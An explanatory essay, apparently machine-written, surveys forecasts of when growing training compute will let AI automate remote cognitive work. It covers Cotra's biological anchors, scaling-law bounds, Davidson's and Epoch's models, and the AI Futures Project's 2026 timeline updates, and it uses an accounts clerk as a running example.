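# How far more training compute can automate cognitive work, and how long adoption takes

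## What it means for work to be automatable, and what training compute is

Cognitive work consists of reading, writing, calculating and deciding, and artificial intelligence can do a growing share of it. The most relevant systems here are large language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions, write code and operate software. Developers have made these models more capable largely by using more computation to train them. Forecasters disagree about how much of the work people do at computers this approach can take over, and how long employers will take to use it once it can.

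A remote job is one that a person can do entirely through a computer. For example, an accounts clerk at a firm that sells building supplies matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders, enters them in the ledger, queries the ones that look wrong and prepares the monthly payments. The clerk could do all of this from home. Forecasters often use remote jobs as a stand-in for cognitive work, as three of them did in a widely read 2023 dialogue, because automating these jobs doesn't require robots.

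### From a training run to a changed job

Several things have to happen before AI changes this clerk's working day. First, a developer trains a model, though not specifically for building supplies firms. At some point a model can read an invoice, detect that the supplier billed for twelve pallets when ten arrived, and draft the query. If it does this as well as the firm needs, the task has reached technical feasibility, which means that some AI system can do it to the required standard, whether or not anyone uses that system.

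Somebody then has to build a product that connects to the firm's accounting software, reads the right inbox and keeps records an auditor will accept. It will probably be an agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a prompt at each one. The product also has to be worth its cost, including the hours people spend checking its work and the losses from its mistakes. The firm then has to adopt it, and even after that the job may change only slowly. The clerk might stop typing in invoices and spend the week on disputes, or might leave and not be replaced.

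Work that a system could do is automatable, even if people still do it. It becomes automated when a system takes it over. Adoption means use in real workplaces, and the adoption lag is the time between technical feasibility and a stated level of use. The level must be stated because the lag to the first paying customer and the lag to half of all firms can differ by many years. Causes of delay, such as security reviews and managers' habits, are separate from whether a model can do the work.

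Models and products are harder to separate than this sequence suggests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, made this point in a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Claude Code, a product that gives a language model access to files and other tools, is far better at programming than the model alone, and much of that improvement took no extra training. Better tools can therefore make a task feasible even with an old model.

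### Tasks, jobs and assistance

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling one supplier's account. A job is a set of tasks plus the work that connects them, such as choosing what to do next, remembering that a certain supplier always invoices twice, and answering for a payment that went astray. A clerk gets better at all of this over the first few months. Continual learning is this ability to keep improving at a job from experience on that job. Whether AI systems need it is disputed.

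*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts two ways researchers have measured automatability, by occupation and by task. In a well-known 2017 study, Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts whether some occupations could be automated as a whole, then trained a classifier on their answers to assess the remaining occupations. Later researchers asked how far machine learning could perform individual tasks within an occupation. These tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do.

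In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 tasks from that catalogue, made by workers with experience of those tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, models succeeded more than 70% of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which covers a lot of the clerk's week. But the study only included tasks that a model can attempt in text, and it counted output of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, a lower bar than many finance directors would set. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a company would give the work to a model.

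Assistance also differs from automation, because an assisted clerk still handles each invoice, only faster, whereas with automation nobody handles it. In a survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. Among staff of Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, the figure was 59%. If invoices fill half the clerk's week and AI cuts the time on them to a quarter, that frees 0.5 × 0.75, or about 38% of the week. Full automation would free 50%. The difference in hours is fairly small, but the assisted firm still needs someone to handle the invoices.

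A job can also lose a task without shrinking. The German tax advisers in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) thought procedural and compliance work, which is roughly what the clerk does, was the easiest to automate. Those who expected more automation were also more likely to expect new kinds of tasks. These are only expectations, but they come from people who run such offices.

### Training compute and what it buys

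Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training software repeatedly compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

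Most of this computation has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of, or feedback from, a particular kind of work. For the clerk's job, the examples might be several thousand old invoices, each with the ledger entry that a competent person made. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training software adjusts it according to a score for the result, which for the clerk's job might depend on whether the accounts balance. The two overlap, since a developer can fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning.

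Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute by adding pre-training and post-training with equal weight, leaving out other computation such as generating artificial training text. This total can mislead because a FLOP does not always add the same amount of ability. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that probably started from the company's earlier GPT-4o, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think before answering. It scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that spending the same amount on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Both models are long out of date, but the accounting problem remains.

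Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, also makes training compute harder to count. The usual figure for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or another measure of performance, from its size, data and training compute. In its simplest form it reads

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the part of the error above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. That is a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase would cut what is left by another 11%. This is why people in the field talk about compute in multiples of ten.

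Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance. But the formula above predicts errors in text, not the payment errors that matter to the clerk's employer. Particular skills can also appear abruptly while average performance improves smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step.

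AI improves through algorithmic progress as well as spending on hardware. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same ability with less training compute. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) lists it alongside bigger computing budgets among the reasons some people expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work within about a decade. Forecasters measure both together as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year.

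In a hypothetical example, a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year and a new one with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. By then, better methods can reproduce the old model's ability with a quarter of the original compute, a fourfold gain in efficiency.

Effective compute = 5 × 10²⁵ × 4 = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The developer used five times as many operations to train the new model as the old one, and better methods made each operation as useful as four in the base year, so the new model had twenty times the compute in base-year terms. The factor of four is uncertain because researchers have to estimate it by comparing models on a particular test, and a method that saves three quarters of the compute on mathematics problems may save much less on invoices.

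### How much the wording of a forecast matters

The best-known forecasts of full automation come from AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023 and released the results in January 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two similarly worded questions. One concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other concerned "full automation of labor", when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

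| Machines better and cheaper at | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2023) | 50% chance by (2022) | 50% chance by (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The 2023 dates for an even chance are 69 years apart, which is odd because an occupation is made of tasks, or is itself one big task. If machines beat people at every task, they should also beat them at every occupation, so the date for occupations ought to be about the same or earlier. Different respondents answered the two questions, so the group's answers are inconsistent even though no individual need have contradicted themselves.

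Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. Respondents may not think of a job as the sum of its tasks. Also, only the task question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. That exercise could plausibly have led them to give a later date in the occupation question, though AI Impacts did not test this.

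The question format also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave a year for a set probability, and half gave a probability for a set year. For the task question, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, while answers in the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

The gap also appears in the raw responses, before any curves are fitted to them, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Adamczewski's preferred summary pools the two questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooled summary is fairer than the task date alone, which had received far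 more coverage, but it doesn't explain why the answers to the two questions differ.

The gap cannot be an adoption lag, because the instruction to respondents ruled out that reading. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* nevertheless presented the date of 2116 as evidence of a long delay between technical feasibility and social change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment.

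These dates come from an older survey round. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey this autumn favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress.

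*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a panel survey from April and May 2026, defines artificial general intelligence in terms of both tasks and occupations. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must be commercially available, so a laboratory model with no product around it would not count. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour, so a product too expensive for most employers might still count. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050.

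Another forecast from the same panel shows how quickly such numbers go out of date. It concerned the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. That rate is usually 50%, but the survey used 80%. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, which maintains the measure, had already reported 3.1 hours.

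### The questions in dispute

People already disagree about feasibility, before any question of use arises. Sacher and colleagues asked how much of their present work AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff answered at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Three disputes lie behind answers like these:

- Will models trained with far more effective compute be able to do most remote jobs, including the parts that no list of tasks captures?
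- Could models that already exist do much of this work if someone fine-tuned them on enough examples of it?
- Once a system can do a job, how many years pass before employers commonly use it for that job?

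## The case that more training compute will automate remote work

The usual argument that AI will be able to do most remote jobs has two steps. A forecaster first estimates how much compute it would take, with the methods of some base year, to train a model that can do the work. The forecaster then estimates how fast effective compute is growing and finds the year it reaches that amount. Better methods count as growth in effective compute, so the requirement stays fixed.

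The second step is to extrapolate trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. The first step is harder, because nobody can measure how much compute it would take to train a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers initially tried to estimate this from the human brain, and later from scaling laws and the performance of existing models.

### Estimating the requirement from the brain

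Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, produced the version that later forecasters built on. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra had in mind AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold, either by automating a wide range of jobs or by accelerating research. This is a somewhat different target from remote jobs, though a model that could do the first could probably do a lot of the second. The central formula is

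Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the amount of thinking a person does in one second. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

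H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the model is better than a slightly different one. It is larger for tasks that give feedback slowly. The accounts clerk's next word in an email to a supplier can be judged right or wrong within a second, but it may take months to see whether the clerk's way of handling disputes keeps suppliers on good terms. H multiplies everything else, so if feedback takes a thousand times longer, training on the same number of examples takes a thousand times as much compute.

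Cotra worked through the example of a small model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning a game takes a person hours, so Cotra set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The model is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and an F of 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, it needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. Multiplying by F and H gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. Cotra thought this cost explained why nobody had trained such a model.

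For a transformative model, Cotra considered values of the horizon H from one second to several years. The argument for a long horizon is that such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and standard training is far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play to master StarCraft, and OpenAI's GPT-3 read about 3,000 years' worth of text. So training might have to produce a model with a better learning method of its own. It could take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. Evolution selected animals for learning ability over generations of about that length.

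A developer might get around this in several ways. People can reward a model immediately for steps that tend to help later, as adults reward children for doing homework. A developer can also train a model on short pieces of reasoning and chain them together, and some long-range behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra tried a rough calculation in which a fixed fraction of the examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. A fraction of 20% gives an effective horizon of 4.4 years, and 80% gives 15 minutes.

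Cotra ended up with six estimates and a weight for each:

| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a human brain up to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, typical feedback after 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, typical feedback after 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
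| Brain-sized network, typical feedback after a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Computation in all nervous systems over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The three brain-sized networks differ only in how long feedback takes, but their compute requirements span seven powers of ten. Cotra called this feedback time, or horizon length, the biggest source of uncertainty in these estimates. The low end starts from a lifetime of brain activity, which is only about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra adjusted it upwards because methods in 2020 were less efficient than the brain, and then again because companies could already afford training runs near that size and none had produced such a model.

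The resulting median date was 2050, according to a history of such forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That now looks late, partly because of the second step. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a critic's finding that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow each year.

### An upper bound from scaling laws

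Cotra's estimates span more than twenty powers of ten, which makes them hard to use and hard to test in advance. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) made both criticisms in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* and proposed a method that doesn't involve the brain. They assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if an expert could read months of a model's letters and ledger entries and not be able to tell them from a good clerk's, the model must be at least as good as the clerk at that work.

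They start with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

This is the formula from the previous section with compute split into parameters (N) and training tokens (D), each with its own fitted constants. The floor E exists because even a perfect predictor could not fully predict text.

The useful part is L − E, the error above the floor. In information theory it equals the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model from the humans it imitates. The smaller the gap, the more text the judge needs. In simplified form,

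k ≈ s × c / (L − E)

where k is the number of tokens the judge has to read and c is the total evidence needed, about 1.8 for 90% confidence. Human judges miss things that an ideal judge would notice, so s, the slowdown factor, is how many times more text they need. Barnett and Besiroglu call k the model's "k-performance". Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster would have to watch for 250 moves before being sure it wasn't another grandmaster. Most games end sooner than that, so the program must play at about grandmaster level.

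A typical scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long. Suppose a model must write one that an expert can't tell from a real one, and that the slowdown factor is 53, the median guess in a poll of Epoch AI staff. The gap then has to fall to 53 × 1.8 / 5,600, or about 0.017. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, reaching that gap takes roughly 10³¹ FLOP, compared with about 10²⁵ for the largest training run at the time.

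With the same constants, doubling the length of text that passes takes about 90 times as much compute, so the result is extremely sensitive to guesses. The staff poll put the slowdown factor between about 10 and 290, and the compute requirement differs by a factor of more than a billion between the ends of that range. Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, but Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that would measure it, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word until they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also had little evidence for their choice of how much text a model must get right before it can do a given job.

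The result is an upper bound because a system can be competent without imitating anyone. A Go program may beat every human player with moves no human would make. Training a model to do a clerk's job well should therefore take no more compute than training it to imitate a clerk convincingly, and may take much less. The bound still depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

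Later in 2023, Epoch AI used the bound to calculate dates for transformative AI. Its calculation multiplies spending on a training run by the FLOP a dollar buys, then by the gain from better algorithms. For 2023, $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To turn the upper bound into a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution of compute requirements closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, so a requirement of 10³², for example, became 10³⁰. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as the result of an extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view.

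### From one threshold to a rising share of tasks

Both methods estimate a single threshold, but employers will start using models before they can do everything. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) instead tracks how the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do changes as effective compute grows. These tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber's choice of how to fix a leak, so the category is wider than remote work.

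Davidson weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. If a clerk earned $40,000 that year and spent half the week on invoices, the invoices count for $20,000. By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily perform" a task if adapting the software and workflow would be profitable and would take less than a year for an organisation that made it a priority. A system can meet this definition even if no employer uses it, but not if integrating it would take two years. Davidson says AI could fully automate a share of tasks only if there is also enough computing power to run copies for everyone who now does them.

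The model mainly estimates how long it will take to go from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It uses Cotra's approach to estimate the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, then assumes how much less is needed for 20%. It also includes a feedback loop in which AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research and chip design, so effective compute grows faster and the later part of the transition takes less time.

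Davidson considers the framework more reliable for the growth of AI's abilities than for the growth of its impact. Regulation could hold back impact for decades, or adoption could speed up as systems improve. Physical limits also constrain impact. In the report's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology stay the same.

With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040 as the year when AI could do all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project says that training compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

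Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this to the whole economy. The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it works as a loop:

- Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute.
- Some of that compute goes into training models and the rest into running them. The two amounts together determine the share of tasks AI can do and how much AI labour is available for each.
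- Automated tasks raise economic output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

Using more compute for training expands the range of work AI can do, and using more to run models lets AI do more of the work it is already capable of. An economy with a very capable model but hardly any chips to run it on would automate very little, so the split between the two uses matters. *GATE* models a planner who chooses the split and the level of investment that are best for consumers over the long run. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will take. Real investors don't, and an optional setting for uncertainty tends to lower investment and slow automation.

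*GATE* doesn't establish how much compute the clerk's job requires. Its link from compute to tasks follows earlier theoretical work, including Cotra's. Its list of tasks is fixed, so automation never creates new ones, and it treats manual and cognitive tasks alike. It also leaves out shortages of training data. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gives a date of 2034 with its median settings.

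### How long the span would take

Suppose the distance from 20% to 100% of tasks is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. If growth is steady, the time needed is

years = log(10,000) / log(growth per year)

In a slow case, training compute doubles each year and better methods double the effect of each unit of compute, so effective compute grows fourfold a year. In a fast case, training compute quadruples each year and better methods multiply its effect by 2.5, which was Epoch AI's central estimate of past yearly progress in image recognition, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 6.6 years in the slow case and 4 years in the fast one.

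| Factor between 20% and 100% of tasks | Years at 4× a year | Years at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 4 |
| 100,000,000 | 13.3 | 8 |

The wait is 40% shorter with fast growth than with slow growth, whatever the span. The largest span in the table takes four times as long as the smallest. The starting point matters at least as much. Going from Cotra's shortest feedback category to the longest adds seven powers of ten to the compute requirement, which takes 7 more years of fast growth or almost 12 of slow growth. The compute requirement therefore affects the wait most, and it has the least evidence behind it.

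The growth rate could change partway, though. If effective compute grows fourfold a year for the first factor of 100, which is half the span, and AI's help with research then raises the rate to sixteenfold a year, the slow case takes 5 years instead of 6.6. Limits on money and chips could also slow growth. If growth starts at tenfold a year but falls to twofold a year after the halfway point, the fast case takes 8.6 years instead of 4.

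### Three forecasters in 2023

*AI Timelines* is a three-hour written dialogue, moderated by Habryka in November 2023, between Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. All three gave a median estimate of how long it would be before AI systems could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's was 4 years (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). These dates are for when replacement becomes feasible, not when AI is adopted. Kokotajlo and Cotra both reasoned from training compute, but Erdil thought there was only a 50% chance that this framework captured most of what matters.

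Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute requirement was a few powers of ten lower than Cotra's. Kokotajlo put less weight on the comparison with the brain and expected that a model could learn mostly from tasks with quick feedback, with long tasks as a "cherry on top". Kokotajlo suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If each prediction covers one second, the two parts come to at most 10¹⁴ seconds each. The long tasks would then at most double the compute needed for training and raise the average horizon to about two seconds. The middle category in Cotra's 2020 estimates had a typical horizon of nearly nine hours, about 16,000 times as long.

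By 2023 Cotra largely agreed with this picture. Language models plus "tinkering" now seemed the default route, and Cotra credited Kokotajlo with having been closer to the truth in 2020. But Cotra still expected that larger models and more tinkering would be needed, partly because models were poor at in-context learning (picking up a task from the prompt, without further training) and failed on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. Cotra compared the second problem to self-driving cars, whose vision systems seemed good enough years before the cars could handle rare situations.

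Cotra had also been surprised by how slowly useful products had appeared. Kokotajlo agreed, and admitted to having assumed too readily that some company would take the fastest route. But Kokotajlo thought this meant a delay of a few years at most and did not change the compute requirement. A company that uses AI for its own research can also skip much of the work of making a public product.

They also disagreed about timing. In 2023 developers could still scale up quickly by buying more existing chips, but within a few years further growth would depend on expanding chip production, which is slower. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before this slowdown, while Cotra thought it would more likely arrive afterward, when each further tenfold increase in compute would take longer. Habryka thought the disagreements over products and chip supply explained some,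 but not most, of the gap between their views.

### Replacing the brain with measured performance

Kokotajlo later left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, although its members' median estimates were somewhat later.

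The group's forecasting model, released in December 2025, keeps effective compute but drops the brain. It works from the record of existing AI models instead, and its first target is an "automated coder", a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The steps are:

- Take METR's measurements of time horizon on coding tasks and relate them to effective compute.
- Guess what time horizon an automated coder would need.
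- Extend the trend to that horizon and read off the effective compute.
- Estimate when effective compute will reach that level, allowing for slower growth in chips, money and staff, and for AI's own help with research.

The group expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because AI systems should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and exponential growth would never make the horizon infinite. For the period after the automated coder arrives, the model simulates "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) and then how fast AI could improve itself. In most of its simulations, better software contributes more to progress than additional training compute does.

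At its release the model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had, mostly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. One of its builders, Eli Lifland, added another year and a half to the model's median to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. The forecasts then moved earlier twice in 2026:

| Median date for an automated coder | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
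|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | none given | none given | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the first move. New models had kept to the fast trend in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one. If the doubling time stays at four months, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo lowered it on a judgement about one model, which shows that the forecast still depends a lot on intuition.

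Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that time horizons were a weak anchor. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite number would do, and people disagree about how steeply the trend should bend. The August update therefore added two other anchors and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

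months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The starting uplift is uncertain. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, but Kokotajlo thought they were probably overestimating. With the other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

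The other new anchor is the leading AI developer's revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The group extrapolates that relationship to the revenue it expects a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

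All three anchors gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which the group found somewhat encouraging, though it admitted that its members might have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed their existing views. The 80% ranges were still wide, from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland and from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo. From August, the group also stated that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments or companies.

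In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. At that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### The move to 2027

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become much faster, largely because AI was helping with research, and the group shortened its forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, focused on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They all now expect it in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

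They calculated that METR's estimate meant AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave later dates:

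- Research taste, if it keeps improving at its recent rate, reaches the required level in July or September 2027.
- A chart from Anthropic of how far AI has automated its research tasks points to late 2027.
- Self-reported gains in researchers' productivity, extended exponentially, point to mid-2028.

These results are less independent than they seem, because several rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If progress at Anthropic has been unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, most of the dates are too early. The dates from the simple extrapolations could instead be too late, because they leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

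A superhuman AI researcher would automate only one occupation, and an unusual one, because AI companies have more data on it and more reason to automate it than they do for the work of accounts clerks. For remote work in general, the group's forecast is for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it says could automate all white-collar work. Its members put the chance of such AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's 2023 median for the automation of remote jobs, about the end of 2027, is therefore close to the whole group's current view.

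Cotra and Davidson, who built the earlier compute models, have moved in the same direction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in its estimate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. It treats the estimate as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on whether AI can keep improving itself quickly with a fixed amount of compute.

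## The case that scaling leaves out abilities that jobs require

The forecasts above assume that enough effective compute will produce AI with every ability that remote jobs require. Ege Erdil, who gave the latest date of the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue, thought this assumption was about as likely to be true as false. Erdil roughly agreed with Cotra if it was true, but otherwise saw no clear route to AI that can do every remote job and expected the long wait typical of technologies that seem possible but that nobody knows how to build. In the transcript that Habryka published, Erdil therefore gives a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs takes more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than 175.

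Erdil accepts that more compute makes models more capable, but he has doubts about abilities that nearly every competent employee has and that seemed to be improving much more slowly in models than mathematics or coding. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked with Matthew Barnett on the scaling-law bound described earlier, shares much of this view but gives somewhat earlier dates.

### Abilities that employers take for granted

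Suppose the accounts clerk leaves the building supplies firm for a hospital. The software, suppliers and approval rules are all different, but the clerk is competent within a few weeks. This is transfer, the use of a skill in a setting unlike the one where the person learned it. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra called the extreme human case "savannah-to-boardroom" generalisation, because a brain that evolved for hunting antelope can also run a company. Cotra expected AI systems working as engineers to be more like grizzly bears, with coding instincts as ingrained as a bear's instinct for catching salmon, and much less able than humans to learn something new. Cotra thought they could still speed up AI research, because developers would train them specifically for it. Erdil considered weak transfer one of the main reasons to expect AI to have a limited effect on the economy.

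The clerk also learns within a task. If a supplier's credit notes arrive formatted as negative invoices, the clerk works out what they are one day and handles ten more the next. Cotra was unimpressed by how GPT-3 did this. After seeing a few English sentences with French translations, it could translate the next one, but it already knew both languages and had only worked out what the task was. GPT-4 was better and could learn the rules of a new party game, but it was still far worse at this kind of learning than at coding. To retain what it learned for months, a model would also need continual learning.

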